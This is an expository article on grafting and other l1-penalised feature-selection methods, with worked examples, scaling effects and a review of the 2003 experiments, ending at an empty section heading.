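# Grafting and other ranked feature-selection methods for understanding which inputs drive a trained model

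## Ranked lists of inputs and the questions they answer

Feature selection methods choose which of the available inputs a predictive model will use. A hospital may hold thousands of measurements on each patient, and a document classifier may have one input for every word in its vocabulary. Many of these inputs are unrelated to the outcome being predicted, and many others repeat one another. Some methods pick inputs one at a time and rank them in the order picked. Researchers have often read these lists as showing what drives a model, with the most important inputs at the top.

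Grafting, short for "gradient feature testing", is one of these methods. In *Grafting*, Perkins, Lacker and Theiler (2003) proposed building a model by adding one input at a time and retraining after each addition. They listed several practical motives for selecting inputs: shorter training, faster predictions, less storage and a more intelligible model. Computing time mattered in the problems they had in mind. In a companion paper, *Online Feature Selection using Grafting*, Perkins and Theiler gave the example of labelling every pixel of an image by its texture, where each input comes from a filter that may be slow to compute. The later habit of reading grafting's output as an explanation rests on just one of the listed motives, intelligibility.

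### A small linear classifier

A *feature* is one input to a model, either a raw variable or a quantity computed from raw variables. Take a classifier that predicts whether a patient has an infection from two features: x₁, body temperature, and x₂, the white-cell count in the blood. Both are on a common scale, on which the average patient has the value 0 and one standard deviation counts as 1. The classifier computes

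f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and predicts infection when f is positive. The *weights* w₁ and w₂ are numbers learned in training that set how much each feature contributes to the output, and b is a constant. With w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = 0.5 and b = 0, a patient with an average white-cell count and a temperature two standard deviations above average gets f = 3.

Training requires a measure of prediction error, called the *loss*. Perkins and colleagues used the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where y is +1 for one class (here, infected patients) and −1 for the other. For the patient with f = 3, the loss is about 0.05 if the patient is infected and about 3.05 if not, so a confident mistake has a loss about sixty times that of an equally confident correct answer.

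The *gradient* of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the average loss changes as that weight changes slightly. If raising w₁ by 0.01 lowers the average loss by 0.002, the gradient is −0.2. Training repeatedly moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss, until no small change lowers it further.

A low loss on the training patients does not guarantee good predictions for new ones. With few patients and many features, some features will separate the infected from the healthy by luck, and training will give them weight anyway, which is called *overfitting*. Perkins and colleagues also point out that if the features separate the two classes of training patients perfectly, making all the weights larger keeps lowering the loss, so training never settles on final weights.

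### Three penalties on the weights

The usual remedy for both problems is to minimise the loss plus a *penalty*, a term that depends on the weights and whose strength is written λ. Three versions of the penalty matter here. To see how they differ, suppose the loss for a single weight w is the parabola (w − a)²/2, so that without a penalty the weight would settle at a. With λ = 0.5, the weight settles as follows.

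| Penalty | Cost added to the loss | Result if a = 1.2 | Result if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | λ for each non-zero weight | 1.2 | 0 |
| l1 | λ times the sum of the absolute weights | 0.7 | 0 |
| l2 | λ times the sum of the squared weights | 0.6 | 0.15 |

An l1 penalty can hold a weight at exactly zero because the absolute-value function has a corner there. Moving the weight away from zero in either direction increases the penalty by λ per unit of weight. The move lowers the total objective only if the loss falls faster than that, which requires the size of the loss gradient at zero to exceed λ. Grafting applies this same test to every feature not yet in the model. In the toy calculation, the gradient at zero has size a and λ is 0.5, so the weight with a = 1.2 becomes nonzero and the weight with a = 0.3 stays at zero. The l2 penalty has no corner. Its slope is 2λw, which is zero at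 w = 0, so any nonzero loss gradient there moves the weight. An l2 penalty therefore shrinks weights but generally leaves none at exactly zero.

The l0 penalty is the most direct way to limit the number of features, since it counts them. But it makes the best solution hard to compute, because it creates many local minima, points where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere. The l1 and l2 penalties are convex, or bowl-shaped, so when the loss is also convex, as it is for the classifier above, every local minimum is a global one. Perkins and Theiler note that the first power of the weights is the smallest for which this holds. The l1 penalty, which statisticians call the lasso, is thus a compromise that gives exact zeros and keeps the problem tractable. All of this assumes that the features are on a common scale, since otherwise the size of a weight, and hence its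 penalty, would depend on the choice of units.

Perkins and colleagues compared the penalties in a small experiment. They drew ten training points for each of two classes, with two informative features, and then added up to twelve features whose values they had shuffled to remove any information about the class. They averaged the error on fresh data over 200 random repetitions. The classifiers with no penalty or with l0 did worst. The l2 penalty did slightly better than l1 while most features were informative, but l1 did better as more uninformative features were added. Once these made up more than two thirds of the total, the error levelled off under l1 but kept rising under l2. The poor result for l0 is somewhat uncertain, because comparing every subset of features was too slow and they approximated it by dropping one feature at a time.

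They therefore credited l1 and l2 with serving accuracy, and only l0 with serving practical motives such as intelligibility. This is slightly awkward for anyone who wants to read grafting's output as an explanation, because the basic version of the method depends on the l1 penalty. They justified l1 on the grounds that it predicts well and is easy to optimise, which doesn't establish whether the features it selects also explain the model.

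### Subsets and rankings

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes three kinds of selection method, which differ in how they relate to training. A *filter* scores features before any model is trained, for instance by each feature's correlation with the target (the quantity to be predicted). A *wrapper* trains a model on each of several candidate subsets of features and keeps the subset that predicts best. An *embedded* method selects features during training, as an l1 penalty does when it holds weights at zero.

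Filters need little computation, but they ignore the model that will use the features. Wrappers take the model into account but need far more computation, because they search over subsets of features, and thirty features already have more than a billion subsets. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2017) report in *Feature Selection* that this is why practitioners seldom use wrappers. Embedded methods, including grafting, fall between the two.

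Any of these methods may output a subset or a ranking. A subset only separates the features kept from those dropped, while a ranking puts them in order and can be cut at any point to give a subset. Methods that add or remove one feature at a time produce both. Their subsets are nested, each differing from the previous one by a single feature, and the order of the additions or removals is a ranking.

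What a feature's rank means depends on what the ranking measures. In a filter that scores features singly, the fifth feature has the fifth-highest score, and that score would be the same without the four above it. In an *entry order*, the sequence in which a method such as grafting adds features, the fifth feature was the most promising addition to a model that already contained the first four, and it might have come first without them. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that the features most relevant to the target usually make a suboptimal set for prediction because they overlap, and that a set that predicts well may leave out many relevant features.

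### Information, need and use

People may take a feature's high rank in a list as the answer to any of three questions.

- *Information*: does the feature carry information about the target in the data?
- *Need*: does a newly trained model need the feature in order to do well?
- *Use*: does this particular trained model use the feature?

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) draw much the same distinctions, calling them statistical, risk-based and functional relevance. They add causal relevance, which concerns how intervening on the feature would affect the target.

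Information is a property of the data, so one can study it without training a model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all, or whether a given biomarker adds anything once all the others are known. A feature can be informative in the first sense but not in the second. Unless stated otherwise, "information" here means what a feature tells us about the target on its own.

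Whether a model needs a feature depends on the kind of model as well as on the data. To test this, we compare the lowest loss that a family of models can reach with and without the feature. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x₂ and the target both equal the square of x₁. Since x₂ can be computed from x₁, it adds no information. A linear model still needs x₂, because no straight line in x₁ fits a parabola. A more flexible model could square x₁ itself and would not need x₂.

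Whether a trained model uses a feature is a property of that one fixed function, and we can test it by changing the feature and watching the output. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) measure this with model reliance, which is the model's loss after a feature is scrambled divided by its loss before. A value of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature, and a value of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss.

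The answers can come apart in a very ordinary situation. Suppose that the hospital in the earlier example records each temperature twice, in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. On the common scale the two columns are identical. Now consider two trained models:

Model A: f = 1.5 × Fahrenheit + 0.5 × white cells

Model B: f = 0.75 × Celsius + 0.75 × Fahrenheit + 0.5 × white cells

Models A and B give the same output for every patient. The Celsius column carries a good deal of information about infection, but no new model needs it, since training without it would put the weight on Fahrenheit. Model A does not use Celsius, although model B does, so a ranking of model A's features would correctly put Celsius last. A reader who took that ranking as a report on the data would wrongly conclude that temperature in Celsius has nothing to do with infection.

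Raskutti and colleagues work through the simplest version of both cases, with a feature and its exact copy. The two models give identical outputs on ordinary patient records, because the two columns always agree there. Their outputs differ only when the columns do. If the Celsius thermometer fails and its column reads 0 for everyone, model A still gives f = 3 for the patient with the high temperature, but model B gives only 1.5.

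The opposite mismatch also occurs. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with five features, of which x₁ and x₂ were near-copies of each other and had no connection with the target. They trained a linear model that also included products of features on 70% of the cases. It predicted the rest almost perfectly, but it contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two halves of this term cancel in normal data, so it does no harm. Shuffling x₁ alone broke the cancellation and made the predictions worse, so x₁ appeared on the list of important features. The list correctly shows that the model uses x₁, even though x₁ carries no information about the target and isn't needed to predict it.

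Conflicting lists also arise without a specially constructed example. The same guide describes an analyst with 731 days of records from a bicycle-rental scheme, twelve features, and a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Shuffling each feature in turn gives one ranking, and leaving each feature out and retraining gives another. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records are among the top six in both rankings, but the order differs. Both rankings may be correct, because shuffling tests what the existing forest uses, while retraining tests what a new forest would need.

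Papers on explaining models now stress this separation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right way to attribute a prediction to its inputs depends on whether one wants to describe the model or the data. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing importance scores, warns that scores based on a model's loss are not equivalent to measures of statistical dependence.

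Entry order comes closest to showing which features the model needs, but only in a limited sense. A feature enters because adding it to those already included can lower the loss of the model in training. The procedure does not measure how informative the feature is about the target on its own. The final model's weights may also be distributed quite differently from what the entry order suggests, since each round of training can change all of them.

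Answers about which inputs a model uses also hold only for that model. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models may predict almost equally well while relying on different features, so they compute the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all the well-performing models in a class. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, whose formula outsiders cannot inspect. They fitted a broad class of models to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. To apply this conclusion to COMPAS itself, they had to assume that some well-performing model in their class relies on those features to the same degree as COMPAS does.

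## How grafting adds features one at a time

Grafting trains a model and ranks its features in a single run. Training can change only the weights of features in the *active set*, and the weights of all other features are held at zero. Grafting adds features to this set one at a time and records their entry order.

### The procedure

For a linear classifier with an l1 penalty of strength λ, the basic algorithm of Perkins and colleagues runs as follows.

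1. Set every weight to zero and fit only the constant b, which carries no penalty.
2. For each unused feature, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that feature's weight.
3. Find the largest of these gradients, ignoring sign. If it does not exceed λ, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the feature with the largest gradient into the active set.
5. Refit the model by minimising the loss plus the penalty over all the active weights, starting from their previous values. Then return to step 2.

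Grafting is fast because step 2 computes a gradient, which requires no training, unlike running a wrapper. Step 5 is also fairly fast because the old weights are usually close to their new best values and only the newest weight has to change much.

The feature with the largest gradient isn't always the best one to add. The gradient measures how steeply the loss falls when a feature's weight first starts to change, and the loss may level off soon afterwards. In *Efficient Structure Learning of Markov Networks using L1-Regularization*, Lee, Ganapathi and Koller compared grafting with an older rule that estimates the whole gain from adding a feature. The older rule moves the new weight to its best value while holding the other weights still, and records how much the objective improves. They describe grafting as more optimistic, and the gain as a better estimate that usually takes slightly longer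 to compute.

### Why the threshold is λ

The threshold in step 3 comes from the corner of the l1 penalty at zero, and a short calculation confirms it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to an unused weight. Moving that weight from zero to a small value ε changes the loss by about gε and adds λ|ε| to the penalty, so the objective changes by about

gε + λ|ε|.

If ε is positive, this equals (g + λ)ε, which is negative only when g is below −λ. If ε is negative, it equals (λ − g)|ε|, which is negative only when g is above λ. So some small move lowers the objective if |g| > λ, and none does if |g| < λ, which is the gradient test. The feature's new weight has the opposite sign to g.

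Lee, Matsushima and Yamanishi (2017), in *Grafting for Combinatorial Boolean Model using Frequent Itemset Mining*, state the test using subdifferentials. A subdifferential is the range of slopes a function has at a corner, and here it runs from g − λ to g + λ. A feature may enter only if this range excludes zero. With λ = 0.1, a feature with a gradient of −0.6 passes because its slopes run from −0.7 to −0.5, while one with a gradient of −0.09 fails because its range, −0.19 to 0.01, includes zero.

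Adding an l2 penalty, which has no corner, doesn't change the test. With only an l2 penalty, almost every feature would eventually enter the model, and Perkins and colleagues see no advantage in grafting then.

### An example with three features

Suppose the target y is a number and the loss is half the average squared error,

½E(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − w₃x₃)²,

where E stands for the average over cases. All the variables have mean zero, each feature has variance 1, and λ is 0.1. Features x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and x₃ is independent of both. The covariances of the three features with y are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6. These figures would arise if y were x₁ + 0.6x₃ plus unrelated noise, in which case x₂ has no effect of its own and is related to y only through x₁.

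For this loss, a feature's gradient is equal in size to the feature's covariance with the current error, which is y minus the prediction. Every prediction starts at zero, so each gradient is initially equal in size to the feature's covariance with y.

| Round | Gradient of x₁ | Gradient of x₂ | Gradient of x₃ | Feature admitted | Weights after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | x₁ | w₁ = 0.9 |
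| 2 | active | 0.09 | 0.6 | x₃ | w₁ = 0.9, w₃ = 0.5 |
| 3 | active | 0.09 | active | none | unchanged |

In the first round, x₁ has the largest gradient, so it enters the model. Refitting minimises ½w₁² − w₁ + 0.1w₁ (plus a constant), which gives w₁ = 0.9. Without the penalty term 0.1w₁, the weight would be 1.0.

The gradient of x₂ now drops from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09, because x₁ already accounts for nearly everything x₂ could predict. The gradient of x₃ stays at 0.6, since x₃ is unrelated to x₁. So x₃ enters with a weight of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. In the third round x₂ fails the test, and the procedure stops.

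Ranking the features by their correlations with y would have put x₂ second, but grafting leaves it out whatever the value of λ. The remaining gradient of 0.09 exists only because the penalty pulled w₁ down from 1.0 to 0.9. In general, this gradient equals 0.9λ, which is always below λ. So x₂ is informative about y, but it adds nothing to a linear model that already has x₁.

### The gradient for a classifier

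With the logistic loss and m training cases, the gradient for feature j is

∂L/∂wⱼ = −(1/m) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢⱼ / (1 + e^(yᵢf(xᵢ))),

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for case i. If we read f as the logarithm of the odds that a patient is infected, then 1/(1 + e^(yᵢf(xᵢ))) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. For a patient with f = 3, this is about 0.05 if the patient is infected and 0.95 if the patient is healthy. The sum therefore measures how well the feature separates the two classes, with most of the attention on the patients whom the current model gets wrong.

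In the first round, the model contains only the constant, and the formula reduces to half the covariance between the feature and the class label. If all features have the same variance, the first feature grafting adds is therefore the one a correlation filter would rank first, though the two rankings can differ from second place on.

Two unused features can have the same correlation with the diagnosis but different gradients. For example, with two infected and two healthy patients, the current model might give f = 3 for one infected patient, f = −3 for one healthy patient, and f = 0 for the other two. One feature separates the first pair and is zero for the second pair, while the other separates the second pair and is zero for the first. The gradient of the second feature is about ten times as large, because the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the wrong answer for the patients with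 f = 0 and only 0.05 for the others.

The formula can also be read geometrically, in a space with one axis for each training case, where the model's current outputs are a single point. The direction of steepest descent at that point is the change in the outputs that would lower the loss fastest. Giving a feature a small weight moves the point along the feature's own column of values. The gradient for that weight is, up to the factor 1/m, the dot product of the column with the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. If all the columns have the same length, the feature with the largest gradient in magnitude is the one whose column, or its negative, points most nearly in the direction of steepest descent. Perkins and Theiler note that the slope of the loss needs to be computed only once after each refit, so testing each further feature takes a single dot product.

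### One optimum, several routes

When grafting stops, every feature with a nonzero weight has a gradient of size exactly λ, opposite in sign to its weight, since otherwise refitting would have changed the weight further. Every other feature then has a gradient of size at most λ. In the example, the final gradients of x₁ and x₃ both have size 0.1, and that of x₂ has size 0.09.

If the loss is convex, these conditions guarantee that no other set of weights does better. Let w be the final weights and v any others. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so

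L(v) ≥ L(w) + Σⱼ gⱼ(vⱼ − wⱼ).

The two conditions also ensure that, for each weight,

λ|vⱼ| − λ|wⱼ| ≥ −gⱼ(vⱼ − wⱼ).

Summing this second inequality over all the weights cancels the sum in the first, so the loss plus penalty is at least as large at v as at w. The proof does not depend on the order in which the features entered. Lee and colleagues also conclude, for Markov networks (which model how multiple variables vary together), that the rule for introducing features affects the computing time but not the final model.

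We can check this by adding the three features in a different order. Perkins and Theiler designed an online version of grafting for features that arrive one at a time, which applies the gradient test to each feature as it arrives. Suppose x₂ arrives first. Its gradient is 0.9, so it enters, with a weight of 0.8. Next comes x₃, which enters with a weight of 0.5. When x₁ arrives, its gradient is 1.0 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so it enters too. Refitting then moves the weight of x₂ back to zero and gives x₁ a weight of 0.9. The final model is the same as before, but the entry order is now x₂, x₃, x₁, which puts x₂ first even though the model doesn't use it.

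This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the entry order as a description of the finished model. The final gradients can't rank the features either, because they have the same magnitude, λ, for every feature in use, so the ranking is available only from a record of the run.

Perkins and Theiler warn that to reach the optimum online, a program must explicitly remove weights that return to zero, because the corner in the penalty can disrupt the optimiser. Whenever a new feature enters, the program must also retest those it rejected earlier, because their gradients can rise as well as fall. Suppose a fourth feature has a covariance of 0.05 with y and a correlation of 0.5 with x₁. It fails at the start, but once x₁ is in the model with a weight of 0.9, the size of the fourth feature's gradient is |0.05 − 0.45| = 0.40, and it passes easily. Retesting takes longer as rejected features accumulate,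 so Perkins and Theiler suggest limiting retests when time is short, though the result may then fall short of the optimum.

Later solvers don't add features one at a time. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) describes a general family of working-set methods, which solve the problem on a subset of the variables, check whether the answer is optimal for the full problem, and add more variables if it isn't. Grafting is the special case that adds only the variable that most violates the optimality condition each time. *Beyond L1* (Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) presents the solver skglm, which under an l1 penalty scores each unused feature by how far its gradient exceeds λ, or zero if it doesn't. These scores are the margins by which features pass grafting's test, but skglm adds features in batches. In the example, a first batch of two would contain x₁ and x₂,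 with no order between them. Refitting would leave x₂ at zero, x₃ would follow in a later batch, and the model would again be the same.

Different routes may not lead to the same model, because more than one set of weights can be optimal. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the optimum is unique with probability one if the features come from a continuous distribution, even when there are more features than cases. This holds for both squared and logistic loss. The unique solution also has no more nonzero weights than there are training cases, so a model trained on 100 patients can use at most 100 of its thousands of features.

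When features are discrete, such as the presence or absence of words, or are exact duplicates of each other, there may be infinitely many optimal solutions. They all make the same predictions on the training cases and have the same total absolute weight, and no feature has a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another. But they may use different features. Tibshirani gives an example with five cases and ten features in which two algorithms reached different optima for the same λ. One used four features and the other three, so whether the fourth feature looked important depended on the algorithm.

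The other qualification is that the gradients may contain errors. In large Markov networks, exact gradients take too long to compute, and approximate ones become less accurate as the network gets denser. Lee and colleagues point out that different rules for adding features can then lead to very different results. They found that rules that add the more relevant features early work much better.

### A fixed charge for each feature

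Perkins and colleagues got their best results from grafting by combining the l1 penalty with an l0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount λ₀ for each feature in the model. With the l1 penalty alone, they often could not find a λ that gave good predictions without admitting many largely irrelevant features, because λ affects both which features enter the model and how much their weights shrink. In the example, raising λ to 0.3 would keep out every feature with a gradient below 0.3, but it would also shrink the weight of x₁ from 0.9 to 0.7 and that of x₃ from 0.5 to 0.3. The l0 penalty discourages extra features without shrinking the weights of those that stay.

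A gradient cannot show whether a feature justifies a fixed penalty, because the penalty is the same for any nonzero weight. Grafting therefore adds the feature, refits the model, and compares the objective before and after. If the objective has risen, the algorithm restores the previous model. It could then try the next candidate, but Perkins and colleagues recommend stopping at the first failure in most cases. In the example, adding x₃ lowers the loss plus l1 penalty by 0.125, so x₃ stays if λ₀ = 0.1. With λ₀ = 0.2, the objective rises by 0.075, and grafting returns a model with only x₁.

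If every feature costs the same, as in a plain linear model, the charge does not affect which feature comes next and simply cuts the list short. The charge can also vary, so that a laboratory test costs more than a thermometer reading, and then the choice of the next feature needs an estimate of its gain. Perkins and colleagues had noticed that each newly added weight tends to be smaller than the one before. They therefore take the size of the last added weight, |w|, as an upper limit for the next one. Leaving out any l2 penalty, the most hopeful estimate of the change in the objective is

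λ₀ − |w|(|g| − λ).

The algorithm picks the feature with the lowest value of this estimate, which is rough. For x₃ in the example, the estimated reduction before the penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, more than three times the true reduction of 0.125.

With the l0 penalty, grafting is no longer guaranteed to find the optimal solution, because that penalty is not convex. Two features together might reduce the loss by more than their combined penalty even though neither would do so alone, and grafting would stop before trying the pair. Perkins and colleagues describe the result as a greedy approximation at best. They prefer to keep λ₀ fairly small, since the risk of a poor solution shrinks as λ₀ falls relative to λ.

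### The scale of the features

A gradient depends on the units of its feature. If we double all the values of x₃ in the example, its correlation with y stays the same but its covariance with y becomes 1.2. Its gradient at the start is then 1.2, so it enters ahead of x₁.

The final model also changes slightly. The doubled feature gets a weight of 0.275, equivalent to 0.55 on the original scale instead of 0.5, because it needs only half the weight to have the same effect and so incurs half the penalty. The change of units therefore reverses the ranking but barely alters the predictions. The gain-based rule that Lee and colleagues considered would have kept x₁ first, since adding x₁ lowers the objective by 0.405 and adding the doubled x₃ lowers it by only about 0.15.

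Perkins and colleagues deal with this by *standardising* each feature, as in the infection example, so that it has mean zero and standard deviation one on the training data. They rescale new data in the same way. This removes the effect of arbitrary units such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it does not make the comparison neutral. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows this for features that take only the values 0 and 1.

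Suppose that having a certain symptom raises y by β, that a share q of the patients have it, and that it is uncorrelated with the other features. After standardising, its gradient at the start has size β√(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5β if half the patients have the symptom and about 0.1β if 1% do. The rarer symptom must therefore have about five times the effect of the more common one to enter at the same point. Dividing each feature by its largest absolute value is also common, and it suits sparse data such as word counts because zeros stay at zero. This scaling leaves 0/1 features unchanged, so the gradient becomes βq(1 − q) and the ratio rises to about 25.

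In a simulation by Larsson and Wallin with 500 cases and 1,000 binary features, twenty of the features had the same true effect but differed in how evenly they split the cases. Without scaling, the lasso consistently gave a weight of zero to the one that took the same value in 99% of cases. Dividing each feature by its variance, q(1 − q), where q is the proportion of cases in which it equals 1, removes this bias. But it also magnifies noise, so as a feature approaches a constant, the probability that the lasso selects it approaches 1, whatever its true effect. When binary and continuous features are mixed, someone must also decide how many standard deviations of temperature, for example, are comparable to having a symptom.

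On real data, the choice of scaling can change which features enter first. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to four public datasets, once after standardising the features and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value, and recorded the first five features to enter as the penalty weakened. The two lists differed, most of all on two of the datasets. On one of these, triazines, the five features with the largest weights after standardising all had a weight of zero under the other scaling, with the penalty strength set by cross-validation in both cases. An analyst who reports an entry order should therefore also report the scaling, because the order depends partly on it.

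### Growing a neural network

The gradient test needs only a model whose output changes smoothly with its weights, so Perkins and colleagues also used it to build neural networks. Their network contains *hidden units*. Each takes a weighted sum of some features plus a constant and passes it through the S-shaped function

g(a) = 2/(1 + e^(−a)) − 1,

which runs from −1 to +1 and equals 0 at a = 0. The network's output f is the sum of the hidden units' outputs plus another constant.

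Training starts with no hidden units. At each step, grafting can either create a new hidden unit connected to one feature or connect another feature to an existing unit. It computes a gradient for every possible connection of either kind, adds the connection with the largest gradient if that gradient exceeds λ, and refits. With n features, h hidden units and t completed steps, there are n possible new units and hn − t possible new connections to existing units. A network with 100 features and three hidden units would have 390 candidates after ten steps.

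The gradient for a connection to an existing unit is the same sum over cases as in the linear classifier, except that each term is multiplied by the slope of g at the unit's current input for that case. The slope is ½ at an input of zero but only about 0.09 at an input of 3, so cases where the unit's output is already close to its limit contribute little to the gradient.

A new unit starts with an input of zero for every case, where the slope is ½, so its gradient should be half the corresponding gradient in the linear classifier. The formula that Perkins and colleagues print for new units omits this factor, although it follows from their definition of g. A program that used the printed formula would favour new units over new connections by a factor of two and add some features too early. For example, a feature with a printed gradient of 0.15 has a true gradient of 0.075, which fails the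 test at λ = 0.1, and refitting would leave its weight at zero. It's unclear whether the error affected the program used for the published experiments or only the text.

In a network, the order of entry is harder to interpret than in a linear model, because it ranks connections, and the same feature may enter several times through different hidden units. Ranking features by their first connection can mislead, since a feature that enters early and once may matter less than one that enters later and often. The loss is also no longer convex in the weights, so the stopping rule guarantees only a local optimum, and the path training takes may affect the final network as well as the ranking.

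### The computing time

Perkins and colleagues estimate how much time grafting saves compared with training all the weights at once. Let m be the number of training cases, p the number of weights, s the number of weights that grafting selects, and τ the time to compute one derivative for one case. The constant c is 1 if the objective is exactly quadratic and larger otherwise.

Training all the weights takes about cp rounds of optimisation, each of which needs p gradients over m cases, for a total of cmp²τ. Grafting spends its time on two tasks. Testing the unused features takes about mpτ per step, or mspτ over s steps. Refitting k active weights takes about cmk²τ, which adds up to cms³τ/3 over the whole run. The total is

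(msp + cms³/3)τ.

With 1,000 cases, 1,000 weights, 20 selected features and c = 1, grafting takes about 22.7 million τ. Full training takes 1 billion τ, about 44 times as much. Nearly 90% of grafting's work is testing gradients, so Perkins and colleagues see little benefit in a faster variant that adjusts only the newest weight at each step. That variant amounts to a simple form of boosting and may not reach even a local optimum.

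Grafting is faster only when it selects few features. By the same formula, it loses this advantage once it selects about 137 of the 1,000, because refitting time grows with the cube of s. The real threshold is probably higher, since the formula ignores the time saved by starting each refit from the previous weights. Perkins and colleagues state in their abstract that the time grows at most with the square of the number of features. This is consistent with the formula only if the number selected grows much more slowly than the number available.

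## Tests of grafting and its faster versions

A selection method is easiest to check on artificial data, where the experimenter knows which features matter. Perkins and colleagues therefore generated three of their five test datasets and took the other two from a public repository.

### The 2003 experiments

Their artificial task, *threshold max*, has ten informative features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is +1 if the largest of the ten exceeds a threshold, and −1 otherwise. With n_r informative features, the threshold is

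2^(1 − 1/n_r) − 1,

which puts half the cases in each class. For ten features it is about 0.866. Any one feature exceeds this value in about 6.7% of cases, and the label is then certainly +1. In all other cases the feature is almost useless, since the chance of a +1 only falls from 50% to 46%. So each feature says very little alone, but the ten together determine the label exactly.

The datasets differ in the features added to the informative ones. Irrelevant features have the same distribution as informative features but no connection with the label, and redundant features are exact copies of informative ones. The last two columns of the table give the processor time for linear grafting and for training all the weights of the same linear model at once.

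| Dataset | Features | Training cases | Test cases | Grafting (seconds) | All weights at once (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 informative, 90 irrelevant | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| B | 10 informative, 90 copies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 10 informative, 490 copies, 500 irrelevant | 100 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 216.9 |
| D | 649 descriptors of handwritten digits (task: is it a 0?) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 350.4 |
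| E | 278 attributes of heart recordings (task: is the rhythm normal?) | 280 | 140 | 0.4 | 58.9 |

They compared eight algorithms. Grafting built a linear classifier and a neural network, each with both an l1 and an l0 penalty. Ordinary gradient descent trained the same two kinds of model on all the features with only an l1 penalty, and the program then dropped any weight smaller than a ten-thousandth of the largest. The other four were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate the classes by as wide a margin as possible. Two of them used every feature, one with a straight boundary and one with a curved boundary. The other two had curved boundaries but used only ten features, which a wrapper chose for one and a correlation filter chose for the other. Ten is the right number for the artificial tasks, so these two SVMs had information that grafting was not given.

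To score the selected features on the artificial tasks, Perkins and colleagues defined *saliency* as

n_g/n_r + n_g/n_f − 1,

where n_g is the number of informative features selected, counting a feature and its copies once, and n_f is the total number selected. The first fraction is the share of the informative features that the algorithm found, and the second is the share of its selections that were worth making. Selecting exactly the ten informative features scores 1, and selecting none of them scores −1. Selecting all 100 features of dataset A scores 0.1.

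On dataset A, the grafted network selected the informative features almost perfectly and had by far the lowest error. Linear grafting also selected good features, but all the linear models misclassified about 36–38% of the test cases because no straight boundary fits this task. A poor model can therefore still produce a nearly correct list of the features that matter in the data. The network had an advantage over the curved SVM because, as Perkins and colleagues acknowledge, its structure is better suited to the threshold max task.

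The results on dataset B were similar. Both versions of grafting picked small sets with few duplicates, and the grafted network again had the lowest error. The correlation filter did worst because it can choose several copies of the same feature. Grafting avoids this because the gradient of a copy drops sharply once the original is in the model. But it can't distinguish the original from its copies, since identical columns have the same gradient. If each informative feature has nine copies, ten billion selections would all have a saliency of 1.

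These results are good evidence that grafting can find the right set of features, but they don't show how well it ranks them. The ten informative features play identical roles in threshold max, so no order among them is more correct than another, and chance variation in the sample determines which enters first. Saliency also ignores order.

The clean selections were also largely due to the l0 penalty. On dataset A, cross-validation (testing each setting on held-out parts of the training data) chose λ = 0.0003 and λ₀ = 0.005 for the linear classifier. An informative feature has a correlation of about 0.12 with the label, so its gradient at the start is about 0.06. With 1,000 cases, an irrelevant feature typically has a gradient of about 0.016 by chance, which is some fifty times λ, so the gradient test alone would have admitted nearly every feature. But adding a feature with gradient g to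 a nearly empty logistic model lowers the loss by only about 2g². That is about 0.0067 for an informative feature, which exceeds the l0 penalty of 0.005, and about 0.0005 for a typical irrelevant one, which does not. The gradients ranked the informative features first, and the l0 penalty stopped the selection at roughly the right point. The l0 penalty also means that these runs are not guaranteed to find an optimal solution.

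Grafting, the wrapper and the filter all failed on dataset C. With only 100 cases, each of the 500 irrelevant features has about a one-in-four chance of reaching a correlation of 0.12. Only the two SVMs that kept all the features did much better than guessing. An analyst with real data would have had no saliency score to reveal the failure, and the list of features selected from dataset C would have looked just like the lists from A and B.

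On the digits, most algorithms misclassified about one test case in a thousand. Grafting did so with about 1% of the features, or six or seven out of 649. Those features were enough for the task, but the others may also be informative, and a different handful might have done equally well. On the heart recordings, the linear SVM had an error rate of about 20% and the other algorithms about 25%. With 140 test cases, the difference is about seven patients and could easily be due to chance. Grafting again used only a small fraction of the features.

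Grafting was over 300 times faster than full training on the digits but only about twice as fast on datasets A and B. Perkins and colleagues' formula for computing time predicts ratios of about 100 and 7, respectively, so it gets the trend right but not the sizes. Grafting gave a smaller speedup for the neural network. It took 12.1 seconds on dataset A, compared with 14.6 for full training, and both methods took 13.1 seconds on dataset B. Full training of the network failed to converge on the three larger datasets, so the times can't be compared there.

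### Admitting several features at once

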